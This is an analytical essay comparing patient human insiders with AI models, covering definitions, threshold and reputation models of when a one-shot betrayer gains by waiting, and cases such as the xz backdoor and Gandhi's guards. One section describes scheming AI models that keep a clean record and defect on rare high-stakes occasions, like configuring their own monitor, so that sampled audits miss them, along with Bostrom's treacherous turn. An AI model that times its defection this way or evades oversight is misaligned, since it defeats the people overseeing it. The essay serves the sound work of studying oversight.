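# Patient insiders and single betrayals: why they are hard to catch, in people and in AI models

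## Insiders, audits and the problem of a single late betrayal

Banks, armies, hospitals and nuclear plants all have to give dangerous access to people they trust, and occasionally one of those people uses it to do harm. On 31 October 1984, two bodyguards of the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, assassinated her. One of them, Beant Singh, was a long-standing guard and her personal favourite, as Bunn and Sagan (2014) note in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a study of security failures written for managers of nuclear sites. An inspector reviewing his earlier shifts would presumably have found him doing his job.

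Singh was an insider, meaning a person with legitimate access to what he could harm. The word also fits an AI model with such access, such as a coding model that can change a company's software. Official usage has moved towards this sense, which depends only on access. Until May 2023 NPSA, the British authority for personnel security, reserved the word for someone who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. It now applies the word to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives nearly the same definition. Because the new definition covers everyone on the staff, the employer's task changes from finding insiders, who under the old definition were already guilty, to working out which insiders will do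 harm, and when.

Both agencies also count carelessness, such as an email to the wrong address or a click on a phishing link. Those accidents can do serious harm, but nobody chooses when they happen. Defection is narrower and means that an insider knowingly uses its access against those who granted it. The motive can be almost anything. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), a guide for nuclear sites from the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion. A bank manager who helps thieves empty the vault because they have kidnapped his family defects in this sense, though few people would call him disloyal.

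A patient insider is already willing to defect but behaves well while waiting for a valuable enough opportunity. The insider is waiting for a rise in the stakes, meaning what it would gain by defecting at a given moment. A guard who has a buyer for stolen metal would gain nothing by defecting while the strongroom is empty, but a great deal on the night before a shipment leaves. The IAEA points out that insiders can use their access, authority and knowledge to choose both the most vulnerable target and the best time, which may be during maintenance or when nuclear material is being moved. Meanwhile, the patient insider builds up a clean record, a history in which no one has observed any misconduct. Until the act, that record can be identical to an honest colleague's.

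Patience is how long an insider waits before doing harm. Insiders also differ in how they spread the harm over time. In a single betrayal, the insider does all the harm in one act or very few. In low-and-slow harm, the insider divides it into many steps, each small enough to pass as normal variation, such as taking a few grams from a batch when the scales can't reliably detect a loss that small. The IAEA makes the same distinction for nuclear theft, which it calls "abrupt" or "protracted", and advises sites to plan for both. Some schemes combine the two. An insider might hoard small amounts of material in a hidden spot on the site and then carry it all out at once, or might tamper with safety equipment over a long period to prepare one act of sabotage. Such preparation gives a watchful colleague something to notice, but a bodyguard who shoots the person he protects with the gun he carries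 every day may not need to prepare.

### Three histories behind a clean record

An investigator looking back from the day of a betrayal may find that the insider intended it from the start, that a loyal person turned, or that the offending had gone on unnoticed for years. Before that day, these cases look much the same from outside.

Some insiders take a job in order to do harm. CPNI's *Insider Threat in a Pandemic* (2021), a note from NPSA's predecessor, lists them first among the people to be aware of, separately from existing staff whom a third party recruits or coerces and staff who start on their own. They seem to be rare. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) examined 150 Americans who had spied or tried to, and concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy. *An outsider's perspective on insider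 risk*, an article in a British police science magazine, cites a 2013 study that attributed only 6% of insider incidents to people who joined with malicious intent. Both findings rest on cases that came to light, so they would miss skilled infiltrators. Still, a great many infiltrators would have to have gone undiscovered for them to outnumber other insiders.

Far more often, it seems, the insider starts out loyal and turns later. Bunn and Sagan describe many cases in which employers had no sign of trouble until long after hiring, because the employees "became criminals only once on the job". Their examples include Gandhi's guards and Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime worker who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992. A quarter of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before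 they decided to try espionage.

Someone who turns after being hired really was loyal until then. An auditor who examined those earlier years would find nothing because there was nothing to find, and the interviewer who approved the person made no mistake. The person starts waiting only after turning. In June 1984, Gandhi's government moved against Sikh separatists who held the Golden Temple in Amritsar. If that is what turned Beant Singh, he waited five months at most, however long he had guarded her.

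Some insiders betray their employers continually. John Walker, a US Navy man with access to its codes, betrayed the service's trust for 20 years, as Herbig (2017) recounts in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*. In a personnel file, such a spy can look just like one who is waiting to act. Herbig and Wiskoff count at least six Americans who were rescreened and kept their clearances while they were spying. But Walker wasn't waiting, and each new betrayal gave the Navy another chance to catch him. The Navy's checks failed, and better checks of an ordinary kind might have fixed the problem.

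So only a planted insider, or one who has already turned, can be patient in the strict sense. If someone was really checking, a clean ten-year record is good evidence that an employee has not been stealing every month. It is much weaker evidence against a planted agent who is willing to wait years, because such an agent would take care to keep a clean record. It is also a poor guide to whether an honest employee will turn in the future.

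### Sampled checks and rare offenders

An organisation that cannot inspect everything usually inspects a sample. A random audit is a check of actions chosen by chance, and the audit rate is the share of actions checked. Suppose a clerk makes 1,000 payments a month and an auditor checks 20 of them at random, an audit rate of 2%. The clerk cannot know which 20 will be checked, so he cannot behave honestly only on those. If he pads every tenth payment, the auditor will probably catch him within a month or two. But if he makes one enormous transfer to himself and leaves the country, the auditor has only a 2% chance of checking that payment.

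The other common approach is to look for dangerous people rather than dangerous actions, but such people are rare. The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait someone is looking for. If five of a ministry's 10,000 cleared staff are spies, the base rate is one in 2,000. A false alarm is a warning about someone or something harmless, such as when a hospital's software flags a night-shift nurse for opening patient files at three in the morning, as her job requires. When the base rate is very low, false alarms can far outnumber true ones even if the warning signs are real. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known American spies had shown at least one of the behaviours or conditions that federal guidelines treat as a security concern. They still concluded that these signs cannot by themselves predict espionage, because the signs are so common among cleared staff and spying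 is so rare.

A check that finds the culprit may still come too late to help. Discovery after the act helps if someone can undo the harm or stop the offender from repeating it. If an auditor finds the padded payments in March, the employer can dismiss the clerk before April and may get some of the money back. The IAEA's measures against insiders include locating and recovering stolen material, which is at least possible with metal in a suitcase but not with a secret that a foreign government has already read. In Gandhi's case the harm was permanent and the guards needed no second attempt, so even the best investigation could protect only her successors.

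Checking after the fact can deter some people, because they know they may be investigated. The IAEA expects that an insider who relies on stealth rather than force would probably give up if identification looked likely. Fear of being identified is less likely to deter someone who is ready to die for the cause or who plans to be abroad before the audit starts.

### The same worry about AI models

AI models now have the kind of access that makes a person an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the safety research group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reports that the US military runs models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil service has passed 1.3 million users. It recommends that deployers in such settings treat the models as insider risks. Most official definitions still define an insider as a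 person. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, adding material on AI that people use to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The guide does not explicitly count AI agents as insiders. Rex Booth, the security chief of the software company SailPoint, argued in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that the category now includes them.

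Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. That seems right for access, but it is too strong for defection, because their notion of insider risk includes honest mistakes, which models plainly make, and their examples of sabotage and deception come largely from research settings. They grant that such behaviour in controlled tests does not necessarily carry over to models in use.

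Patience is a concern with scheming models, which are AI models that pursue goals their developers did not intend and strategically hide this. Such a model might do excellent work on nearly every task and misbehave only on a few valuable occasions, such as when an engineer asks it to set up the software that will monitor it. Reviewers who check a random 2% of its actions would probably never see one of those occasions, and its clean record would falsely reassure them, as a planted guard's does. A trigger is a specific input or circumstance, perhaps a date or a phrase, that switches on behaviour otherwise absent. It could produce a similar pattern even if the model has no strategy and does not weigh the stakes.

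*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an early statement of this worry, which Bostrom named the treacherous turn. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it grows smarter, but strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough. Bostrom imagines researchers who test a system in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and conclude that smarter means safer because its conduct improves with each gain in intelligence. But the researchers can't tell from these tests whether the system has good values or cooperates only because it can't yet win a fight, since the results would be the same in both cases.

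Bostrom also describes a case closer to the guard who turns than to the planted spy. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it does this by giving helpful answers and earning good profits. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Until then it has concealed nothing, and even the most searching test of its intentions would have found no plot. It starts concealing its intentions only if it thinks of the new method before it is strong enough to use it.

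Both stories are thought experiments about a system that grows powerful enough to defeat all resistance. A patient insider needs much less, only an occasion when a few actions can do irreversible harm. Later writing on AI oversight therefore distinguishes concentrated failures from failures spread over many actions. In a concentrated failure, the harm comes from so few actions, or happens so fast, that reviews of sampled actions miss it or finish too late. When a failure is spread over many actions, sampling will eventually put some of them in front of a reviewer, who must still recognise the problem.

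## Why a disloyal insider may gain by waiting

An insider who can do serious harm only once has to choose when to do it. If he acts now, he probably loses his access for good. If he waits, a better opportunity may come, but his employer may move him to another job first. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Robert Axelrod, 1979) describes the same choice for governments with double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. Using any of these for a surprise risks revealing it, so a government has to decide whether the current event is worth that risk or a more important one is likely to come.

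### The double agents and D-Day

Axelrod drew on *The Double-Cross System* (1972), a history by J. C. Masterman, an Oxford academic who had helped run Britain's double agents in the Second World War. MI5, the British security service, caught the spies Germany sent to Britain and persuaded many to keep reporting to Germany under British control. Other double agents, such as the Spaniard Juan Pujol García, codenamed Garbo, had wanted to work for Britain from the start. To Germany, these agents were insiders, and German commanders trusted their reports, so the agents could mislead an army.

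They earned that trust with true information. A committee under Masterman chose facts that were harmless or would arrive too late to help. In November 1942 Garbo mailed the Germans accurate news of the Allied landings in North Africa. His letter had a postmark from before the landings but arrived after the landings had begun. His handlers regretted the delay and praised the report.

The British used this trust in June 1944. The agents had been reporting that a large army, most of it imaginary, was waiting in south-east England to cross to Calais. Three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack was still to come. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much the agents contributed to this, since German commanders already thought Calais was the most likely place for an invasion.

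Masterman's committee had long had one great deception in mind and was prepared to lose its agents over it. But the Germans went on believing Garbo and awarded him the Iron Cross that summer. The British had underestimated the chance of getting away with a betrayal and being able to do it again, which matters a good deal to anyone planning one.

### The threshold formula

Axelrod and Iliev extended the 1979 model to attacks on computer systems in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). They call anything the attacker could use a resource, and mention an insider as one example. The same mathematics can describe an insider whose resource is his own access.

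Each period, say a year, brings stakes of some size, s. The insider knows this year's stakes and how often stakes of each size come up, but he can't predict the stakes in future years. He picks a threshold, T, and defects in the first year when s is at least T. G(T) is his average gain in the years when he acts. If the stakes follow the roll of a fair die and he acts only on a 5 or a 6, then G(5) is 5.5. A higher threshold saves his access for larger gains, but he acts less often and may wait a long time for them.

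The model has three more quantities. The discount rate, w, is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now, and Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9. Persistence, P, is the chance that the resource will still be usable next year if the owner doesn't use it now. For an insider, this is the chance that he gets through the year without being transferred, made redundant or shut out by a new lock. Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource survives being used. It is high for a storekeeper who pilfers and close to zero for a bodyguard who shoots the prime minister.

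Let V be the value of the insider's position to him, averaged over everything that might happen. With probability Pr(s ≥ T) he acts this year. He then gains G(T) on average and keeps his position for next year with probability S, which is worth wSV today. Otherwise he waits, and what he has left is worth wPV. So

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

Collecting the terms that contain V on one side gives

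V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The best threshold maximizes V. A shortcut to finding it is to compare acting with waiting. Acting on stakes s is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the insider should act when s is at least w(P − S)V, which is what he expects to lose by exposing himself.

Axelrod and Iliev calculated the best threshold for the die. They first varied Persistence, assuming that using the resource halves its chance of survival. At a Persistence of 0.1, the owner should act on any roll, because the resource will probably be gone next year anyway. He should wait for at least a 2 at 0.6, a 3 at 0.8, and a 4 at 1.0. They then held Persistence at 0.8 and varied Stealth. The best threshold is 3 if Stealth is 0.4 or less. It falls to 2 at a Stealth of 0.5, and to 1 at 0.7, because the resource will then probably survive being used.

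A single betrayal is the extreme case in which using the resource always destroys it, so S is 0. Suppose also that the insider's job is perfectly secure, so P is 1. With w at 0.9, the formula becomes Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [0.1 + 0.9 × Pr(s ≥ T)]. The table shows the results for ordinary die payoffs and for a second set in which each payoff is double the one before.

| The insider acts on | Chance each year | Value with payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Value with payoffs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
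|---|---|---|---|
| any payoff | 6 in 6 | 3.50 | 10.50 |
| the second-lowest or better | 5 in 6 | 3.92 | 12.16 |
| the third-lowest or better | 4 in 6 | 4.29 | 14.29 |
| the third-highest or better | 3 in 6 | 4.55 | 16.97 |
| the second-highest or better | 2 in 6 | **4.58** | 20.00 |
| the highest only | 1 in 6 | 4.00 | **21.33** |

With ordinary payoffs he should wait for a 5 or a 6, though waiting for a 4 is nearly as good. With doubling payoffs he should refuse even a 16 and wait for the 32. Waiting for the 32 roughly doubles the value of his position, from 10.50 to 21.33. It takes six years on average, and about 16% of such insiders would still be waiting after ten years, with records as clean as an honest colleague's.

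It is possible to wait too long. In the dice game of Axelrod's original article, where the player pays to keep waiting, a player who takes any roll earns $7 on average, one who waits for a 3 or better earns $8.25, and one who insists on a 6 loses $3. A government that waits may also have to accept harm in the meantime. One popular history claims that the British let German bombers destroy Coventry in 1940 rather than reveal that they were reading German codes, although Axelrod notes that two other historians dispute this.

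### When patience pays

Under the shortcut rule, an insider waits for bigger stakes when Persistence is high, because his access will still be there next year, and when Stealth is low, because he can act only once. He also waits longer when a few rare occasions are worth far more than the ordinary ones, which raises V. Axelrod and Iliev name these three conditions. All three fit an employee with a secure job, one chance and a target whose value jumps from time to time, such as a strongroom that is usually empty.

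If the stakes never change, an insider gains nothing by waiting, because acting later brings the same gain, discounted, and the insider may lose access in the meantime. The best policy is to use the resource as soon and for as long as possible, whatever the values of S and P. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that this describes criminals who live off stolen credit card numbers. It may also describe terrorists who want to do harm and don't much mind when.

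An insider who might lose his access has more reason to act early. If the insider in the table had a one-in-five chance each year of losing his access, his best threshold would fall from 5 to 3 with ordinary payoffs, and from 32 to 16 with doubling payoffs. An employer who moves people between posts would therefore face earlier but smaller betrayals from the same disloyal staff.

Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with several real cases, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on four software flaws that someone might have fixed at any time, which suggests low Persistence. Its designers also hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. In the model, the owner of a resource with low Persistence and good Stealth does best to use it quickly, as Stuxnet's owners apparently did.

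Axelrod and Iliev's example of impatience is China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China supplied 97% of world exports of these materials, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. Japan released the captain within three days. Then Japan, the United States and others invested in mines elsewhere so that China could not do it again. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China had used up a durable, conspicuous weapon on a small matter and should have waited for a bigger one.

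Later events count against part of that judgement. China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, and carmakers in several countries had to stop production lines. The weapon remained more effective after its first use than Axelrod and Iliev assumed, much as Garbo did. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Axelrod and Iliev estimated Stealth and Persistence after the event, and they can explain almost any early attack by supposing that the stakes looked high to the attacker, as they do with Iran's hasty attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco.

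They warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving his best resource for later. This warning follows from the model and doesn't depend on the cases. Axelrod had made the related point in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. An employer who has watched a guard through a thousand quiet nights may be overconfident in the same way on the night of the shipment.

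### Building trust in order to spend it

The insider in the threshold model depends on luck, because he can't make a great opportunity come sooner. Economists have studied another reason to wait, which is that good behaviour earns trust that a traitor can use. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Promises don't help, since an enemy can make them as easily as a friend. A person becomes credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or doing useful services. An enemy therefore has reason to behave like a friend at first, and Sobel works out when betrayal becomes worthwhile for him.

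Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give a simple example in which a board fills a post each year for five years. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 a year to the board. An abler candidate is worth 1 if he carries out the board's policy and nothing if he pursues his own, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is loyal. The board would take the safe candidate if it were hiring for only one year, but over five years it takes the abler one.

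If the able man is disloyal, a year in office is worth 3 to him when he pursues his own policy and 2 when he serves the board. A year out of office is worth 1. He serves the board for three years. In the fourth he betrays it with probability one half, and in the fifth, if he still has the post, he betrays it for certain.

In the third year, he does better by staying loyal than by betraying the board. If he betrays it, he gets 3 at once and 1 in each of the two years after his dismissal, for a total of 5. If he serves loyally, he gets 2 that year and his last two years are worth another 4, for a total of 6. In the fourth year, both options are worth 4. Betrayal brings 3 and then 1, while loyalty brings 2 and then an even chance of reappointment for a final year, which makes that year worth 2 on average.

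The board learns nothing from his first three years, because a loyal man and a disloyal one would behave identically in them, so it still puts the chance that he is loyal at one in three. Its estimate rises to one in two only after he behaves loyally in the fourth year, because a disloyal man might have committed a betrayal by then.

The stakes are the same every year in this example, so under the threshold formula he would act at once. He waits because he is rewarded for loyal service and would lose the post by betraying the board. Salonen and Wiberg conclude that attractive jobs can keep capable revolutionaries quiet for a very long time without changing their beliefs. They even think the board should be glad of its uncertainty. It does come out ahead, with about 4.2 over the five years against 2.5 from the safe candidate, but only because the harm from a betrayal is no greater than the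 benefit of a year's good work. If the appointee could ruin the board, it would have to reconsider whether to take the risk.

The threshold model can also include the value of the job. Suppose each honest year in the post is worth b to the insider. If w is 0.9 and there is no risk of dismissal, staying honest permanently is worth 10b. A post worth 0.6 a year is therefore enough to outweigh stakes of up to 6, but outweighing stakes of 32 takes 3.2 a year. An employer who pays too little to prevent betrayal may only delay it. With ordinary die payoffs, for example, a post worth 0.4 a year makes the insider hold out for a 6 when he would otherwise settle for a 5.

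Waiting can also make the victim careless. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) opens with the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had learned to read an opponent's serve and had to resist using the knowledge for most of a match so that the opponent would not notice. In the paper's model, a target sends messages that a spy may be able to overhear. Sending false messages has a drawback for the target, so it sends them only while it is suspicious. Each round without a sign of spying makes the target less suspicious and more truthful, so what the spy overhears becomes more useful.

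A listening spy in this model has some chance of striking in every round, so a round without a strike is weak evidence that nobody is listening, whereas in the board's case three loyal years were no evidence at all. Once the target's suspicion is so low that lying is no longer worthwhile, the target becomes completely truthful, and a spy who is still listening then strikes for certain.

### When a tempted person keeps faith

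In Pei's (2020) *Trust and Betrayals*, everyone gains by cheating, and people differ only in how much. Many other reputation models assume that some people are honest by nature and the rest imitate them. In Pei's model, a long-lived seller faces an endless line of buyers, each of whom buys at most once but can see what happened to all the earlier ones. A buyer who doesn't trust the seller walks away, and both get nothing. If he does trust her, she earns 1 by cheating or 1 − θ by doing good work. The cost of good work, θ, is always above zero, and only the seller knows its value. The buyer gains b from good work and loses c if she cheats.

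A buyer will trust the seller only if he thinks the chance of good work is at least c/(b + c), where b is what he gains from good work and c is what he loses if cheated. If c is nine times b, that chance is 0.9. Pei shows that in the equilibria that are best for a very patient seller, she does good work in about that share of the sales in which buyers trust her, here 90%, and cheats in the rest. The exceptions are sellers whose cost is the highest or the lowest that buyers think possible.

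She can't do this by secretly choosing at random at every sale whether to cheat. Pei proves that in these equilibria her behaviour must depend on her history, and that at some points she strictly prefers one action to the other. Early on, buyers are still learning what kind of seller she is, and her reputation depends only on how many times she has done good work and how many times she has cheated. Even the most reliable kind of seller cheats occasionally, so one bad sale doesn't give her away, and she can rebuild her reputation and then cheat again. Eventually the buyers stop learning, and she can no longer profit from their uncertainty.

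The seller's gain can be modest. If good work costs her 0.5 and buyers think her cost could be as low as 0.2, she earns about 0.54 a sale under Pei's formula, compared with 0.50 if buyers knew her true cost. Pei's results also describe only the equilibria that are best for the seller, and there are others in which buyers never trust her.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a similar but simpler cycle. A sender reports truthfully until trust reaches an upper level, deceives until trust falls below a lower level, and then reports truthfully again.

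Both patterns work only if the victims survive and they or their successors will trust again. Pei's seller is honest nine times in ten because there will always be another buyer. An insider planning a single betrayal expects no further dealings with the employer afterwards, so all that deters him is what he would give up by leaving. If he values the betrayal more than he could value any job, then on these models he will behave well only until the right occasion.

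### How well the assumptions fit real insiders

Axelrod assumed that the stakes do not depend on what the owner of the resource does. This is reasonable for a general who can't choose when the enemy will invade. It fits employees badly, because employers promote people who behave well, and promotion usually brings more access. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a repeated game of advice in which one party controls the stakes. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and increase over time. An employer who starts a recruit on minor tasks is similarly prudent, but also gives a disloyal recruit a reason to wait.

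Waiting can be worthwhile even without luck if the gain from a betrayal grows over time. If an insider can act only once, has a secure job, and values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now, he does better to wait another year whenever the gain is growing by more than about 11% a year. If he also has a one-in-five chance each year of losing his access, it must grow by more than about 39%.

The insider also has to know exactly how high the stakes are today and how high they will be on average in the future. A guard may know the shipping schedule, but few clerks know how often a chance to steal ten million pounds comes up. Even when the stakes are high, the insider's access is useless if it isn't relevant. Axelrod notes that a resource that concerns tanks is worth little in a battle fought mainly in the air.

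A fixed threshold can also fail when today's stakes help predict tomorrow's. A disloyal guard who knows that a small delivery on Monday always precedes a large one on Tuesday should let the small one pass, though he might steal the same delivery in a month when he expects no large one. Axelrod acknowledged that a threshold may not be the best rule when one period's stakes affect the next.

The threshold model leaves out changes of heart, which real people can have when they fall in love, pay off their debts or lose interest in the cause. Suppose the one-act insider with doubling payoffs has a 10% chance each year of giving up the idea. If he foresees this and still wants the betrayal to happen, the risk affects his choice as lower Persistence would, and he should settle for a 16. Even then, about one in six such insiders would give up before a 16 or a 32 arrived, and their employers would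 never learn how close they had come to betrayal.

Axelrod also assumed that the owner cares only about the average gain, but most people are risk-averse and would rather have a sure 16 than a gamble on 32. If the insider values gains by their square roots, so that four times the money is only twice as good, he should act sooner and take less. His best threshold drops from 32 to 16 with doubling payoffs and from 5 to 4 with ordinary ones.

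The threat of a severe fixed penalty, by contrast, can deter small betrayals while encouraging a determined insider to wait for a large one. If every defection, large or small, carries a penalty of 4, only a 5 or a 6 on the ordinary die would leave the insider with a gain, and he does best to hold out for the 6.

These corrections change how long an insider waits and how large a payoff he waits for. Insecure access, wavering motives and fear of risk shorten the wait, while promotion, good pay and fixed penalties lengthen it. Even with these corrections, an insider who can act only once has a reason to be patient, because some occasions are worth much more to him than others.

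### Keeping the stakes level

That reason suggests a remedy, which Axelrod mentions in a footnote about treaties. Negotiators can sometimes divide an agreement into stages with roughly the same amount at stake in each, as in staged troop withdrawals and some arms-control agreements. If one side had to give up all its weapons on a single day, the other would have a strong reason to break the treaty that day. When both sides give up a few at a time, neither can gain enough at any stage to make betrayal worthwhile.

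This is consistent with the result that constant stakes favour acting at once, because a party to a treaty has more to lose by betrayal than the insider of the basic formula. Treaty parties usually want the later stages to go ahead, and each stage is too small to be worth wrecking the rest. The insider gets nothing from staying honest, so he takes the first chance he has.

Levelling the stakes hurts even that insider. The doubling payoffs average 10.5 a year. If the employer could spread the same total evenly, a one-act insider would defect immediately and get 10.5, whereas his position was worth 21.33 with uneven stakes. If he also values his job, the employer gains much more. A post worth just over 1.05 a year would be enough to keep him honest, compared with 3.2 before.

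A bank can keep the stakes more level by moving cash in many small loads, and a laboratory can do so by keeping only a week's supply of a dangerous material on site. Smaller loads could tempt a thief to take a little from each, and catching that kind of gradual theft calls for different checks. Some targets can't be divided. Indira Gandhi's guards could reach the prime minister on every shift, so the stakes were already fairly level, but they were so high that no salary was likely to match them.

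## What is known about trusted people who betrayed

In the summer of 1984, after the army's assault on the Golden Temple, Indira Gandhi and her family received death threats, and extra guards arrived at her house. H. D. Pillai, who was in charge of her personal security, later said the new arrangements aimed to prevent an attack from outside. Other officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of the compound. According to Bunn and Sagan, she refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house.

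The officials wanted to move a whole group of guards, not Beant Singh in particular, and most of the group would presumably never have hurt Indira Gandhi. Moving them might have saved her life, but it would not have shown which of them were dangerous. Beant Singh had a long and reassuring record, while his accomplice, Satwant Singh, had only recently joined the guard and had almost no record to examine. Other guards shot Beant Singh dead soon after the attack, so he never explained when he had decided to kill her.

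Ahmed Wali Karzai was a powerful regional official and the brother of Afghanistan's president. In July 2011 his principal guard, a confidant who had worked with the family for seven years, shot him dead at home. Other guards killed the gunman at once. The Taliban claimed him as their agent, but nobody has publicly proved it. Because this assassin also died, we don't know whether he had planned the killing for seven years or decided on it that week.

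Bunn and Sagan blame such failures partly on the halo effect, in which managers assume that an employee they like is also trustworthy. Guards are a particular worry because they carry weapons and know the defences. In one database of thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts.

### Two years of help from Jia Tan

A clearer case of waiting comes from software. Many computer systems rely on xz, a free program for compressing files. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it for years. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan offered the project a small, harmless improvement. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code records to reconstruct what followed. Tan sent more improvements, which seem fine even in retrospect, and Collin began to accept them.

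In the spring of 2022, two other people started complaining by email that Collin was too slow and should hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that xz was an unpaid hobby, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of that year Tan could change the code directly. On 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first offer of help, Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran the program.

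Andres Freund, a developer investigating unusually slow logins, found the backdoor about five weeks later and warned the public on 29 March. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, though apparently nobody had used it to break in. Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, attributes the discovery to a great deal of luck, helped by a community of developers who like to investigate misbehaving programs. He thinks a government may have backed the operation but calls this speculation. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name.

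The complaints are good evidence that the betrayal was planned early. They came from email addresses that appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and 22 months before the backdoor, whoever wrote them already wanted Collin to give up control. If Tan had been an honest volunteer who later turned malicious, or if someone had stolen the account in 2024, nobody would have had much reason to invent those critics in 2022.

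Collin could hardly have recognised the criticism and the help he was offered as a warning. Corbet points out that slow maintainers of free software often get harsh criticism, and that even well-paid maintainers are happy to accept help from strangers. Some of the project's changes in 2023 now look like groundwork for the attack, but each had a plausible innocent purpose.

Tan waited almost 14 months after gaining direct access to the code, and may have spent some of that time preparing. In late January 2024, developers of another program mentioned a change that would probably have made the backdoor useless. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that this made Tan hurry. If so, Tan acted before the opportunity disappeared, as Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts when Persistence falls.

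### Good employees who turned

Davis Lu had a much longer record at work than Tan. He joined Eaton, a maker of power equipment, as a software developer in 2007. According to the US Justice Department, a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems, and he then began to sabotage them. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers. He had also written a "kill switch" that would lock out other employees if the company disabled his account. When Eaton disabled it on 9 September 2019, thousands of users around the world lost access.

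Lu had put his own initials in the kill switch's name, and investigators traced the code to him. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. The visible warning was his demotion, which his managers had arranged. But companies often reorganise, and few of the people who lose out take revenge.

Unlike an insider who waits for higher stakes, Lu arranged for the worst harm to happen when he had least to lose. An employer who dismisses someone removes the future pay that helped to deter betrayal, and must also cut off the person's access before they can misuse it, a step Lu had prepared for.

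A report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2006) describes a government database administrator whose work had earned letters of commendation and a place on an executive training programme. A few years later she became depressed, quarrelled with male colleagues who overrode her technical decisions, and lost rank. She filed a discrimination complaint and took a job elsewhere. When she heard that the complaint had failed, she logged in to her old employer's database and deleted critical data. Restoring the data took 115 employees 1,800 hours.

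Some people turn late in their careers for reasons outside work. Benjamin Bishop, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, was working as a contractor at the military's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. In 2011, at age 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference. They became lovers, and he answered her research questions with classified information, including nuclear war plans. Herbig reports that he disguised her as a man on the form where he had to declare foreign contacts. Nothing in Herbig's account suggests that he had spent his military career waiting to betray the Army.

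### Open warnings and repeated betrayals

Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, gave his colleagues years of warning. He defended Osama bin Laden and justified suicide bombing in front of peers and supervisors, and an FBI-led task force had obtained his emails to a foreign terrorist. On 5 November 2009, he opened fire at Fort Hood in Texas on soldiers preparing to leave for Afghanistan, killing 13 people and wounding 29.

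Hasan's official evaluations were nevertheless all positive. Bunn and Sagan give several reasons. Removing an officer on security grounds took a great deal of work, and the Army wanted to keep a psychiatrist. Each post kept detailed notes on his behaviour, but the Army destroyed them when he moved on. The evaluations that travelled with him consisted mostly of yes-or-no answers, and supervisors were under pressure not to give bad ratings because the Army was short of mid-ranking officers. A Senate investigation found that the evaluations "flatly misstated" how he had performed. So a record can be clean because colleagues left out what they had seen. Better record-keeping might have stopped Hasan, but it would not have stopped Jia Tan.

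Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, hid his crimes much better than Hasan hid his views, but he committed them repeatedly, spying for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. The 2006 SEI report describes how his pay for spying first relieved his debts and then encouraged him to spend more, so he needed to keep spying. He could also watch the people who might catch him. He searched the FBI's case files for his name, and the bureau once assigned him to study past reports of a mole in its ranks, so he was in effect investigating himself. The FBI identified him only after it paid a former Russian intelligence officer for the file on him.

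A similar, more recent case is that of Peter Williams, who ran Trenchant, a company that sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of those tools over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. When the company learned of a leak in 2024, it put Williams in charge of the inquiry.

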